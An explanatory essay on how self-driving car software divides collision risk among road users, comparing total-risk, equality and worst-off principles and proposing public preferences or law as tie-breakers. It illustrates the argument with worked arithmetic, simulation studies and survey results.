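# Using public preferences and law to settle conflicts between ethical requirements for machines

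## Why machines need a rule for conflicting principles

A self-driving car catches up with a cyclist on a two-lane road while a van comes the other way. To overtake, the car has to pass between them. Giving the cyclist more room makes the car less likely to knock the cyclist down but more likely to crash head-on with the van, which would hurt the van's driver and the car's own passenger. Every distance the car might keep puts someone at some risk, and since the software sets that distance, it contains a rule for sharing out risk.

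Researchers in machine ethics, the field concerned with building moral considerations into software, have proposed several rules for how self-driving cars should handle risk. One is to spread risk equally among the people on the road, and another is to keep the total risk as low as possible. Sometimes a car cannot do both, and one proposal for those cases is to let public preferences and the law decide. The proposal concerns self-driving cars, but the same problem can arise wherever software divides dangers or benefits among people, such as when it matches kidney donors with patients.

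A machine can follow an ethical rule that nobody wrote on purpose. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) lists settings that a programmer has to choose for ordinary driving, such as where the car sits in its lane, how much room it leaves a pedestrian, and how far behind other vehicles it follows. Each carries some risk of a crash, and Goodall argues that once the setting is in the code, an imbalance in that risk becomes a matching imbalance in actual crashes. In an example he takes from a patent, a car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. Moving towards the small car improves overall safety, presumably because hitting it would cause a milder crash. Over millions of miles, though, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and nobody consented to that trade-off. *Ethical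 Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge, 2024) quotes a similar warning from the U.S. Department of Transportation that even where programmers intend no ethical rule, their code "may establish an implicit or inherent decision rule with significant ethical consequences".

Physics does not settle every ethical choice a car faces. Davnall argued in 2019 that a car which must hit something always runs the least risk by braking in a straight line, because of the way tyres grip, and so has no reason to swerve towards anyone. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, answer that the argument fails when the obstacles are at different distances from the car. The argument also covers only emergencies. The car behind the cyclist has working brakes, time to spare and many possible paths, and it still has to choose one.

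### Risk and three ways to share it

In this literature, a person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to that person. Goodall gives the example of a nuclear reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, which is a risk of one life. A car's software calculates this risk separately for each road user, meaning anyone exposed to traffic risk, inside or outside the vehicle.

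Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built software that chooses a car's path by comparing the risks to road users. It generates a set of paths the car could take next, called trajectories, and predicts where everyone else is likely to be. It then calculates the risk each path poses to each road user, scores the paths, follows the one with the best score and repeats the process a moment later. It rates harm from 0, a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, the greatest possible harm. This estimate depends on the speeds and masses of the two parties and on the angle and place of impact. The software deliberately leaves out age and sex.

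Physics alone makes these risks unequal for the people in a collision. In the group's formula, each party's change in speed depends on the other party's share of their combined mass. If a car of 1,800 kg hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist takes about 95% of the change and the car about 5%.

The total-risk principle is to choose the manoeuvre with the lowest sum of risks over all road users. Geisslinger and colleagues call it the Bayes principle, and divide the sum by the number of road users so that a crowded street does not distort the score. The principle is utilitarian because it counts everyone's safety equally and favours whatever leaves people safest as a group, regardless of who bears the risk.

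Under the equality principle, the car chooses the manoeuvre with the smallest differences in risk between road users. The software calculates the difference for each pair of road users and averages the results. The principle is based on the idea that people on the road have the same claim to safety, so a low total risk does not by itself justify an exceptionally high risk for one of them.

The worst-off principle, also called maximin, is to choose the manoeuvre whose greatest possible harm to any one person is smallest. It ignores probability, so a head-on crash with a one-in-a-million chance of happening matters as much as a likely one. The principle comes from the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. Leben applied it to car crashes in 2017, arguing that people would agree on this rule if none of them knew which person in the crash they would be, because each would guard against ending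 up in the worst position. Keeling disputed this a year later with scenarios in which he thought the rule did badly. Geisslinger and colleagues keep the principle but accept that, because it ignores probability, it would count for too much without an adjustment. They therefore allow for an exponent on the harm, which shrinks moderate harms and leaves the gravest almost unchanged.

They hold that no single principle is enough. Their software multiplies the score on each of the three principles by a weight, which sets how much that principle counts relative to the others, and adds the results. It also gives less consideration to the risk to people who caused the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule.

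### Where the tie-breaker comes from

The 2024 paper, which two of the same researchers wrote with Lütge, turns requirements from regulations, technical standards and the ethics literature into a five-step decision procedure for dangerous situations. Poszler and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that "not all requirements/components are mutually compatible", giving the example of equalizing risk and minimizing total risk. They propose using societal preferences or legal considerations as "tie-breakers" and, quoting Katherine Evans, say the purpose is "to resolve fundamental ethical disagreements, and thus garner public acceptability".

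That passage treats preferences and law as if either would do, but elsewhere the paper does not rank them equally. Poszler and colleagues warn against adopting survey results blindly, because people's preferences alone do not show what is right. They want societal values to supplement moral theory only where those values comply with regulations. On that reading, preferences count only within the limits of the law. The paper does not work out what should happen when the law does not address a case and the public is divided.

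The borrowed words come from Evans's Sorbonne doctoral dissertation, *The Implementation of Ethical Decision Procedures in Autonomous Systems* (2021). Evans describes two existing ways of giving a machine a morality. Some designers program it strictly with a traditional theory such as utilitarianism. Others have it learn general principles from large collections of people's moral preferences. She argues that neither approach balances what morality ideally demands with what the public will accept, and she offers her own Ethical Valence Theory to do so. One of her design aims from the start is therefore public acceptability, which depends on whether people would in fact tolerate a rule, whether or not it is justified.

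In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, a later chapter, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) go further in that direction. They offer a method flexible enough for people with different moral positions, and a way to evaluate whether a vehicle's decisions would be socially acceptable. They say outright that they are not trying to define how moral theory requires a vehicle to behave.

Public preferences matter in practice because people can decline to use a machine whose ethics they dislike. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out* concludes that even the best moral program would do no good if it clashed with users' preferences, because nobody would adopt it. But members of the public have different stakes, and a rule that reassures car buyers could well outrage cyclists. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* lists three goals for manufacturers and regulators (being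 consistent, avoiding public outrage and not discouraging buyers) and notes that they may be incompatible.

### What counts as a tie

The word "tie-breaker" suggests a small extra consideration that decides between equally good options, and some choices on the road are like that. Suppose a car meets a cardboard box in the middle of an empty one-way street. The gaps to the left and right are equally wide, the passenger's risk is the same either way, and nobody else is nearby. The two manoeuvres are equal under all three principles. The car could go right because that saves a metre or because it went right last time, or it could choose at random. No one has grounds for complaint, since no one loses anything that the principles protect.

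In the case of the cyclist and the van, however, each principle ranks the manoeuvres clearly, but the rankings conflict. Suppose, using invented figures, that passing close to the van gives the cyclist, the passenger and the van driver a risk of 0.02 each, while passing close to the cyclist gives the cyclist a risk of 0.04 and the other two none. The total-risk principle favours passing close to the cyclist, because the total is 0.04 rather than 0.06. The equality principle favours passing close to the van, because all three people then face the same risk.

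Suppose the road is a little smoother on the cyclist's side. A smoother ride would have been a good reason for choosing a side of the cardboard box, but it is an outrageous reason for doubling the cyclist's risk. The cyclist could ask who decided that a low total risk should override equal treatment, and by what right. Whatever settles the question needs authority, meaning the standing to decide on behalf of the people who will bear the risk. A legislature claims that standing, but it is much less obvious that a majority in a survey has it. The proposal mainly needs to show that it does, because Poszler and colleagues want their tie-breakers to resolve this conflict between equal risk and lowest total risk.

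Some options cannot be compared at all, and these are easily mistaken for ties. Geisslinger and colleagues decline to judge in general whether death or a lifelong disabling injury is the graver harm. Suppose one manoeuvre gives a road user a small chance of being killed, and another gives somebody else the same small chance of being paralysed for life. If the two harms have no ranking, slightly reducing the chance of paralysis does not make the second manoeuvre better than the first. With the box, by contrast, the slightest widening of one gap would have decided the matter. We can therefore test for a tie by checking whether a small improvement to one option would make it the better choice.

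The car still has to go somewhere, so somebody has to choose without being able to claim that the chosen option was better. This choice is often hard to see in the code. The harm scale that Geisslinger and colleagues use measures the probability of an injury that doctors would grade as serious or worse. The software therefore treats a death and a serious but survivable injury as equal, even though its designers declined to compare them.

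### Three jobs for a tie-breaker

Goodall sees an advantage in adding up risks because the method always yields some action, even if only to hold course, whereas a car governed by strict rules may stop on a fast road when those rules conflict. But the method also hides the conflict, because once the designers have fixed the weights, the software will find a lowest score for the cyclist and the van as easily as for the cardboard box. Public preferences or the law therefore have to be applied before the weights are fixed, and they could be used in different ways.

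Designers could show people a scene with a car, a cyclist and a van, ask where the car should pass, and program the answer. This is the simplest way to break a tie, but it settles only that scene. If a truck replaced the van, or a child were riding the bicycle, designers would have to ask again. The car cannot consult anyone as it drives, because the ethical calculation takes about two milliseconds per manoeuvre and Poszler and colleagues already worry that this may be too slow.

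They could set a weight for all cases. With the invented figures above, the gaps in risk between the three people add up to zero when the car passes close to the van and to 0.08 when it passes close to the cyclist. The car will then pass close to the van if equality has more than a quarter of the weight of total risk, and close to the cyclist if it has less. The car will use the same weight in every other case, including cases nobody pictured when choosing it. Poszler and colleagues leave their weights open for this purpose, and suggest that researchers ask people to choose between traffic scenes in which risk is shared differently, then work out the weights from the answers.

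Public bodies already set such numbers. Goodall cites the U.S. Department of Transportation's recommended values of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for each hour of travel time saved. At those rates, saving about 700,000 hours of travel time is worth as much as preventing one death.

Another approach is to rule options out, as Geisslinger and colleagues do with a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking the cyclist would exceed this limit, the car must stay behind, however much time overtaking would save. It may exceed the limit only when it has no other option. They point out that speed limits already involve a similar, unstated trade-off between risk and traffic flow.

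A rule can forbid a car from using certain information, as well as from making certain manoeuvres. Goodall imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A car programmed to maximise safety would always hit the one with the helmet. Many people would find that unfair, so he concludes that the car should perhaps ignore helmets. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving barred cars from considering personal characteristics such as age when choosing whom to hit.

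Ruling out manoeuvres is the least ambitious of these tasks, and perhaps the easiest to defend, but it may leave several available. If both ways past the cyclist fall below the maximum acceptable risk, the car can't use that limit to choose between them and still needs a weight.

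## How equal risk and lowest total risk come apart

Simple arithmetic shows that a seemingly technical choice of weight can determine which of two people the car puts in danger.

### One junction, two manoeuvres

Suppose a car can get through a junction in two ways, and only Anna and Ben are at risk. Manoeuvre P gives each of them a risk of 0.10. Manoeuvre Q gives Anna a risk of 0.01 and Ben a risk of 0.15. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and are far higher than any regulator would accept.

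With U for total risk and E for inequality (the differences between people, all taken as positive and added up), the car looks for the manoeuvre with the lowest cost:

U = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

E = Σ |rᵢ − rⱼ|, counting each pair once

cost = wE + (1 − w)U

The weight w runs from 0, where only total risk counts, to 1, where only equality does.

P has a total risk of 0.20 and no inequality. Q has a total risk of 0.16 and an inequality of 0.14. Switching from P to Q therefore lowers total risk by 0.04 and raises inequality by 0.14. If inequality has weight w and total risk has weight 1 − w, the weighted totals for P and Q are equal when 0.04(1 − w) = 0.14w, which makes w equal to 2/9, or about 0.22. The car chooses P if w is higher than that and Q if it is lower.

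A designer who sets w at 0.20 gives Ben a risk of 0.15, and one who sets it at 0.25 gives him a risk of 0.10. Both could truthfully say they had balanced safety against fairness. Anna does better with the lower weight and Ben with the higher one, and no fact about the junction determines which of them should be favored, so whoever sets w makes that choice.

Many choices do not depend on w. If one manoeuvre has both lower total risk and smaller differences in risk, it is the better choice at every weight, and people who disagree about how much equality matters can still agree on what the car should do.

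### Equality at everyone's expense

Another manoeuvre, R, gives Anna and Ben a risk of 0.20 each. Its inequality is zero, so a car designed only to minimise inequality would choose R over Q, although R is worse for both people. It would also rank R level with P, which is just as equal and half as dangerous. This illustrates what philosophers call the levelling-down objection, which is that if equality is good in itself, then making the better-off worse off is an improvement in one way, even when it helps nobody. Derek Parfit and Larry Temkin are usually cited in this debate.

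Egalitarians can answer that equality is not the only thing that matters, and that R is better than Q in equality but worse overall. Because the cost formula also counts total risk, it gives the same overall ranking, but only while w is below about 0.63. Above that, it ranks R as better than Q.

The problem starts earlier than that, once w exceeds one half. For two people with risks a and b, where b is the larger, the cost simplifies to b + (1 − 2w)a. When w is below one half, the cost rises with the safer person's risk, as it should, but above one half it falls as that risk rises. At w = 0.6, the car would give Anna and Ben a risk of 0.15 each instead of choosing Q, even though this doesn't help Ben and makes Anna's risk fifteen times what it is under Q. At exactly one half, the cost no longer depends on a, so the car minimises the larger risk. This is close to the worst-off principle, except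 that it takes account of probability.

A designer could prevent levelling down by filtering the manoeuvres before applying any weights. The filter would discard a manoeuvre if another one is safer for somebody and more dangerous for nobody. It would remove R, because P is safer for both people, but keep P and Q, because Anna is safer under one and Ben under the other. The levelling-down objection is a good reason not to use equality alone, but answering it does not help resolve the original conflict.

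### One trip or many

Suppose that instead of making a single trip, Anna and Ben pass through the junction every day, and each day one of them, chosen at random, is in the exposed position. Under Q each has a risk of 0.01 on about half the days and 0.15 on the other half, an average of 0.08. Under P each has a risk of 0.10 every day. Over the long run Q is as equal as P and safer for both, so both have reason to want a car that chooses Q, even though on any given day it puts one of them at much higher risk than the other.

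Ben does better under Q as long as he is in the exposed position on fewer than about 64% of his trips, so he need not be in each position equally often.

In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey argues for fairness over the years in which self-driving and ordinary cars share the road. Self-driving cars will probably be expensive at first, and if manufacturers program them to protect their own passengers above all, the danger will shift to people who can't afford one. Berkey holds that the risks of the road should fall equally on everyone whom motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a morally compelling reason to distribute them unequally.

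One of his cases involves a self-driving car that meets a bus in its lane on a cliffside road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the edge and killing all 31 people on board. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its one passenger has a 10% risk of death. The expected number of deaths is about 28 if the car stays in its lane and 0.1 if it hits the wall. Hitting the wall also spreads risk more equally, since the gaps between individual risks add up to about 3 instead of 28. Protecting the passenger is therefore worse on both principles, so we can reject it without deciding how much weight each principle should get.

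P and Q are a harder case because the two aims conflict. In such cases, Berkey gives priority to reducing deaths and injuries, and he points out that this protects his principle from the levelling-down objection. In the formula, w is then so small that equality matters only between manoeuvres with the same total risk, so the car chooses Q.

He thinks this priority will reduce fairness only slightly in practice. In his view, risk should be assessed before anyone knows which situations they will end up in, and assessed that way, a car that minimises total harm also tends to spread risk evenly. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who regularly travels a road only in the direction in which minimising harm puts people in danger.

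Cyclists look like a much larger exception, because repetition removes the conflict only to the extent that people change places. Someone who cycles to work and never drives does not swap places with the people in cars, and is more vulnerable than they are in almost every encounter. If Ben is in the exposed position on three trips out of four, Q gives him an average risk of 0.115 and Anna 0.045. The car will then choose P if w is above about 0.36. If he is in that position on every trip, averaging changes nothing and the threshold is back at 0.22.

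Berkey makes a separate argument about cyclists and pedestrians. Pedestrians expose nobody else to risk and cyclists expose others to very little, whereas people who ride in cars create serious danger for their own benefit. He finds it plausible that people in cars should therefore bear more of the risk. He suggests it may even be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian when that is the only way to protect several passengers from very serious harm. He says he can't defend this in detail, and it fits awkwardly with the priority he gives to reducing total harm, because swerving could well cause the least harm. In that case, responsibility for creating the danger would override both total risk and equality, and somebody would have to decide how much it counts.

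Drivers of ordinary cars will also remain more exposed to risk, possibly for years. Berkey admits that even if self-driving cars are programmed fairly, these drivers will be in more danger than people in self-driving cars, since ordinary cars will go on crashing into each other. He suggests that governments and manufacturers may have to make access to the safer cars more equal, which adjusting a weight can't do.

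### The five-step model, with its numbers

Poszler and colleagues work through a bigger example in their 2024 paper. A self-driving car in trouble must choose between hitting an oncoming vehicle (A1), the vehicle in front (A2), a pedestrian on the pavement (A3) or a wall (A4). They stress that all their figures are placeholders.

Step 1 is to calculate each person's risk by multiplying their probability of collision by their estimated harm. In A1, the car's passenger has a collision probability of 0.5 and an estimated harm of 0.5, so the risk is 0.25. In A3, the pedestrian's figures are 0.8 and 0.9, so the risk is 0.72.

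*Step 2* is to decide whether the situation is hazardous. The model sets a limit of 0.2 for each person's risk, and every option exceeds it for at least one person. The car therefore enters a hazard mode in which it ignores comfort and travel time.

*Step 3* excludes manoeuvres that combine a high probability of collision with severe harm. If the probability is above 0.8, the harm may not exceed 0.7, and if the harm is above 0.8, the probability may not exceed 0.6. The second rule excludes hitting the pedestrian. Poszler and colleagues describe this step as a conditional version of maximin, because it allows a grave harm if it is unlikely.

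Step 4 is to multiply each risk by a vulnerability factor of 1.0 for pedestrians, 0.8 for cyclists and 0.5 for people in motor vehicles. From here on, the passenger's risk of 0.25 in A1 counts as 0.125.

*Step 5* is to compute total risk and inequality from the adjusted figures, add them with a weight of 0.5 each, and choose the manoeuvre with the lowest sum. The results in the table are calculated from unrounded intermediate values.

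| Manoeuvre | Risks before adjustment | Total risk (U) | Inequality (E) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: hit oncoming vehicle | passenger 0.25, oncoming vehicle 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.495 | 0.370 |
| A2: hit vehicle in front | passenger 0.35, vehicle in front 0.25, oncoming vehicle 0.02 | 0.310 | 0.640 | 0.475 |
| A4: hit wall | passenger 0.54, pedestrian 0.04 | 0.310 | 0.850 | 0.580 |

A1 wins, but it has both the lowest total risk and the least inequality, so it would win with any weights. The paper's tie-breakers are meant for conflicts between these two principles, but its only worked example has no such conflict over the winner.

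If something blocked A1, the car would have to choose between the vehicle in front and the wall, which tie exactly on total risk at 0.31. Equality breaks the tie in favour of A2, however little weight it is given. In the published table, Poszler and colleagues round the individual risks before adding them, so A2 comes out at 0.32 and A4 at 0.31. This makes the two principles appear to disagree about second place when they don't.

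The tie also depends on the factor of 0.5 for motor vehicles. With 0.6, hitting the wall has the lower total (0.364 against 0.372). With 0.4, hitting the vehicle in front does (0.248 against 0.256). The vulnerability factor in step 4 can therefore reverse a ranking, just as the weights in step 5 can, so the public or the legislature would have to settle it too.

The factor also changes what equality means. After step 4, a passenger's risk of 0.20 and a pedestrian's risk of 0.10 both count as 0.10, so the two are equal in the model. That may be a good rule, and Berkey's argument about who creates the danger supports it. But survey respondents who say they want "equal risk" may mean something else.

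Poszler and colleagues adapted the duties in step 2 from *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020), whose Ethical Valence Theory also ranks road users by a "valence". In that theory, each road user has a claim on the car that is stronger if their injury would be worse, and the valence adjusts for what the public finds acceptable. Designers could in principle base valences on features such as age or profession, but the five-step model uses only the type of road user, in keeping with legal bans on using personal characteristics. More fundamentally, Evans and her co-authors do not let the car add claims together, because they think a moral reason must concern what happens to a single person. The five-step model does add up the adjusted risks, which makes a conflict with equality possible.

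### A planner that drives in simulation

Unlike the five-step model, which is a written proposal, the planner that Geisslinger and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023 is working software that drives a simulated car.

A person's risk can change during a manoeuvre, and the planner uses the highest value. It sorts the manoeuvres into the four validity levels that Geisslinger and colleagues list in their 2022 preprint: physically impossible, certain to end in a collision if carried out as planned, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid. It keeps only the manoeuvres in the best level available.

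The planner compares valid manoeuvres by risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, so a quicker journey can outweigh some extra risk to a cyclist as long as that risk stays under the limit. If no valid manoeuvre exists, the planner compares only risk. In both cases, it calculates risk as the weighted sum of the three principles, minus a deduction for people who are responsible for the danger.

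The group ran their planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others handcrafted to be dangerous. The scenarios covered cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. The group compared their planner with a selfish planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. Most risks were close to zero with all three, so the group focused on the 100 highest values for each type of road user.

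Planners that took account of risk made everyone safer than the standard planner did. The ethical and selfish planners produced similar risks for the car itself, but the ethical planner produced much lower risks for other people, especially vulnerable road users (pedestrians, cyclists and others with no vehicle around them). Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as a shift of risk from vulnerable road users to the car, which lowers their risk more than it raises the car's. Vulnerable road users still faced the highest risks because collisions harm them more.

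The simulated crashes support this less clearly. Across all of them, the total harm to people outside the car was similar for the ethical and selfish planners. The group attributed the discrepancy to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The simulation also left out responsibility, because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

The experiment has a bigger gap on the conflict between equality and total risk, because it compares a planner that uses three principles at once with one that ignores the risk to everyone else. Any planner that counted a cyclist's risk at all would probably have protected cyclists better than the second one did, so we can't tell from the results how much of the improvement came from equality. Measuring that would require a run without the equality principle. The code is public, so anyone with the right hardware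 could try other weights. According to the instructions in TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, the group's software repository, running all 2,000 scenarios takes about 48 hours with a graphics processor and ten parallel processes.

Later work by other researchers suggests that equality may not have been necessary for the shift. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) simulated 683 scenarios with a car that minimised its own risk, other people's risk, or the average of the two. Their formula contains no equality term. Compared with the car that minimised only its own risk, the car that minimised the average took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The car that minimised only other people's risk did worst overall, because it took on a lot of risk without making others consistently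 safer than the average-minimising car did.

Tolksdorf and colleagues measure a slightly different kind of risk from the Munich planner. They estimate the danger from each person's point of view, including how well that person can predict the car. Overtaking through another driver's blind spot can be safe by the car's own calculation but still count as risky for that driver, who doesn't know the car is there. In one of their examples, the car merges into a narrow gap if the other drivers can easily predict what it will do, and otherwise waits for a wider one. That seems considerate, but reducing this kind of risk is not the same as reducing expected injuries.

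Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for treating risk as the same for both parties to a collision. This is too harsh about severity, since Geisslinger's formula assigns more harm to a cyclist than to the car that hits her. They are right about prediction, because the planner models only the car's uncertainty about other people. They also mention a published comment on the planner, which objected that some of its principles can directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. P and Q are an example of such a scenario.

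*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses the Munich group's cost formula differently, to train a driving program by trial and error on recorded traffic. Training rewards good driving and aims to keep the accumulated ethical cost below a fixed limit, raising a multiplier on that cost whenever the program exceeds the limit. This process sets how much ethical cost counts against speed and comfort. People still have to choose how much equality counts against total risk, because the multiplier scales both together.

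### Why equal weights are not neutral

Geisslinger and colleagues weighted every principle equally in their simulations, but only as an example. They say the final values should come from a "social consensus" among all road users, and they plan to study what users prefer. They also say that countries, cultures or even individuals may want different settings, and that users should have some choice. Consensus among all road users is hard to combine with individual choice, because if Anna owns the car and chooses a low w, Ben bears the result.

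In the meantime, even equal weights favor one side, and which side they favor depends on how the designers wrote the formula.

In the plain sums from the start of this section, total risk grows in step with the number of people, while inequality grows with the number of pairs. Two people make one pair, four make six and ten make 45, so the same weight gives equality more influence as the number of people on the road increases. Geisslinger and colleagues avoid this by using averages for both, a correction known as normalisation. The five-step model does not normalise, and in its four-person example inequality makes up about two-thirds of the cost of the winning manoeuvre, although the weights are officially equal.

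We can see how much difference this makes by enlarging the junction. Under P everyone has a risk of 0.10. Under Q half the people have a risk of 0.01 and the other half 0.15. The table shows how high w has to be for the car to choose P.

| People at the junction | Threshold with plain sums | Threshold with averages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.176 |
| 10 | 0.054 | 0.205 |
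| 20 | 0.028 | 0.213 |

With plain sums and a weight of 0.10, the car chooses Q when there are four people and P when there are ten. It becomes more egalitarian in heavy traffic, though nobody decided that it should. Averages keep the threshold within a narrower range, but it still changes with the number of people, and in the opposite direction. With a weight of 0.15, the car chooses P for two people and Q for four.

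People who are in no danger can also affect the result. If a third person is at a bus stop beside Anna and Ben, with zero risk under either manoeuvre, total risk stays the same, but each manoeuvre's inequality includes two more gaps. Inequality becomes 0.20 for P and 0.30 for Q. The difference between them shrinks from 0.14 to 0.10, and the threshold with plain sums rises from 0.22 to 0.29. A car with a weight of 0.25 would protect Ben only if its sensors missed the person at the bus stop. Designers therefore have to decide who counts as part of the scene before they can choose a meaningful weight.

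Equal weights can also bring back levelling down. With averages, and equal weights on total risk and equality, Q scores 0.08 + 0.14 = 0.22, while R, which gives both people a risk of 0.20, scores 0.20 + 0 = 0.20. If the greatest possible harm is the same in both manoeuvres, their worst-off scores are equal, and the Munich formula with equal weights ranks R ahead of Q, even though both people are worse off under R. In the simulations the planner made other road users safer on the whole, so this can't have been the usual result, but the group does not report checking for it.

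The five-step model has the same weakness. Its winning manoeuvre, A1, puts neither the pedestrian nor the person in the vehicle in front in danger. If each of them faced an adjusted risk of 0.10 and nobody else became safer, inequality would fall so much that the cost would drop from 0.37 to 0.27, and the model would rate the change as an improvement. The filter described earlier would prevent this in both systems.

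The formula in the 2022 preprint divides total risk by the number of road users but does not divide the deduction for responsibility. With four road users, each person's risk enters the total at a quarter of its value. If one of them has a responsibility score of 0.3, the deduction is larger than that quarter, so the combined cost from these two terms falls as that person's risk rises. Geisslinger and colleagues say explicitly that their planner should never try to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit, so this is presumably an oversight in the formula, though one worth checking.

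If the weights come from the public, someone who gives equality a weight of 0.2 has chosen Q if the formula uses plain sums and P if it uses averages, and probably knows neither formula. It makes more sense to ask people directly whether lowering Ben's risk from 0.15 to 0.10 is worth raising Anna's from 0.01 to 0.10, which adds 0.04 to the total risk at the junction. Designers can then convert the answer into the right weight for whichever formula they use.

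## What people say about sharing risk on the road

In December 2021, two researchers in Germany, Krügel and Uhl, showed members of the public a drawing of a self-driving car with another vehicle on each side and asked where between them it should drive (*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, 2024). Moving away from one vehicle meant moving closer to the other, so every answer divided risk between the people on the left and the people on the right.

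### A car on a slider

The self-driving car in the drawing was a slider that respondents moved left or right through 99 positions, starting from a random one. Krügel and Uhl told them that a collision was very unlikely but possible, that coming closer to a vehicle made hitting it more likely, and that a collision would kill everyone involved. The car could not hit both neighbours at once. A red bar under each neighbour showed the probability of hitting it. The overall probability of a collision was lowest with the car exactly in the middle and grew exponentially as the car moved off centre.

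Krügel and Uhl drew up 29 situations, and each respondent judged one of them. In 24 of them, the self-driving car drove between two other cars, each carrying one to five people. In the other five, it had a car on its left and a cyclist on its right. Some respondents had to imagine sitting in the self-driving car, which was otherwise empty.

The 1,807 respondents matched the German population aged 18 to 69 by age, gender and federal state. They don't represent everyone a car might hit, because the sample leaves out children and people over 69, and 78% of respondents drove at least twice a week. According to Krügel and Uhl's 2022 preprint of the study, 4,104 people tried the survey, but 56% of them failed at least one of two questions about how the situation worked and had to leave the survey.

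When each neighbouring car held one person, respondents on average put the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When the numbers were unequal, they put it closer to the car with fewer people, and the shift grew with the imbalance. On a scale where 50 is the middle and higher numbers are closer to the car with fewer people, the trend line for empty self-driving cars rises from about 54 with two people against one to about 61 with five against one. Even at five against one, the average shift was less than a quarter of the space available on the side with fewer people.

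Respondents' answers also depended on which side the fuller car was on, although the side did not affect the risk. According to the preprint, they moved an empty self-driving car about 3.6 positions less when the fuller car was on the right, a bigger effect than adding one more passenger. With five people on the right and one on the left, the average position did not differ significantly from the middle. Krügel and Uhl suspect that respondents were thinking of the emergency corridor that German drivers have to leave between the far left lane and the others in traffic jams. If so, a designer who treated the raw answers as moral preferences would build this driving habit into the car's ethics.

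Age, gender and attitude to risk made no significant difference. The only personal characteristic that did was solving a well-known puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. The quarter of respondents who solved it moved an empty car about three positions further from the fuller neighbour, though this pattern did not appear in the other conditions. If people who reason more carefully give more weight to the number of people in each car, the filter may have tilted the results in that direction. But such a survey probably needs a filter, because an answer from someone who has misread the risks doesn't show their preference about those risks.

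Cyclists got slightly more room than car passengers. With five people in the car on the left, the trend lines put the self-driving car about nine positions further from a cyclist on the right than from a car with one person in it. The preprint reports this difference as significant in a direct comparison, but the overall regression in the published article shows no significant difference. Every collision in the survey was fatal to everyone, so respondents had no reason to think the cyclist more fragile. Krügel and Uhl suggest that a bonus could be justified because cyclists impose less risk on others, which is close to Berkey's argument about who creates the danger. Their later survey of almost 11,000 people in eight countries, *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (2025), gives little support to the idea that people think this way. It found no country in which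 cyclists received a bonus beyond what their greater vulnerability would explain.

### Imagining yourself inside

A collision on either side would kill anyone in the self-driving car, so passengers are safest in the middle, and any move away from it sacrifices some of their safety. Respondents who imagined themselves as the passenger still moved the car. With five people on one side and one on the other, their trend line reaches position 58, compared with 61 for respondents who positioned an empty car. Krügel and Uhl found no significant difference between the two groups.

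A passenger adds one death whichever neighbour the car hits, so two against one with a passenger means three deaths against two. To check that the comparison was fair, Krügel and Uhl also included situations with an empty car and three, four or five people against two, and again found no significant difference. The estimates are imprecise, however. Passengers responded to numbers about a quarter less strongly than the others did, and the standard error on that difference is larger than the difference itself. The survey rules out passengers who ignored everyone else, but it could easily have missed a moderate preference for their own safety.

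To test whether the passengers had realised that they were putting themselves at risk, Krügel and Uhl invited some respondents back and asked where a collision was least likely, instead of where the car should drive. The 51 who used the slider chose position 49.5 on average. Of the 57 who compared two pictures, 50 picked the one with the car in the middle. When asked again in words, 99 of the 108 gave the right answer.

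Nearly all participants understood the geometry, but they may not have felt the risk, since moving a yellow car a few centimetres on a screen had no consequences for them. Krügel and Uhl acknowledge this and suggest repeating the study with money that participants lose whenever "their" car crashes.

### What the middle can mean

In this survey, a person's risk is the probability that the self-driving car hits their vehicle, because every collision is fatal. The total-risk principle adds up everyone's risk, so it favours driving nearer the car with fewer people. The equality principle requires the same risk for everyone. If the self-driving car is empty, that means driving exactly in the middle, however many people are in the cars on either side. The strict worst-off principle favours no position, because the greatest possible harm is death wherever the car drives. A version that minimises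 the highest individual risk also favours the middle.

The average answers therefore lean towards total risk. Krügel and Uhl interpret the middle as pure collision avoidance, the traditional aim of engineers, and conclude that the public wants something more. But the middle is also the most equal position, and the survey doesn't show whether the people who stayed near it were egalitarians or just wanted as few crashes as possible. Some may have stayed there because it looked like the normal place to drive. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* describes a survey in which Meder, Fleischhut and Krumnau found that people preferred default actions when judging what a car should do in the face of a collision. None of the three principles gives weight to defaults.

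Moving the self-driving car off centre is also ambiguous. A respondent who wanted equal expected deaths in the two neighbouring cars would have moved it towards the one with fewer people, which treats the cars equally rather than the people in them.

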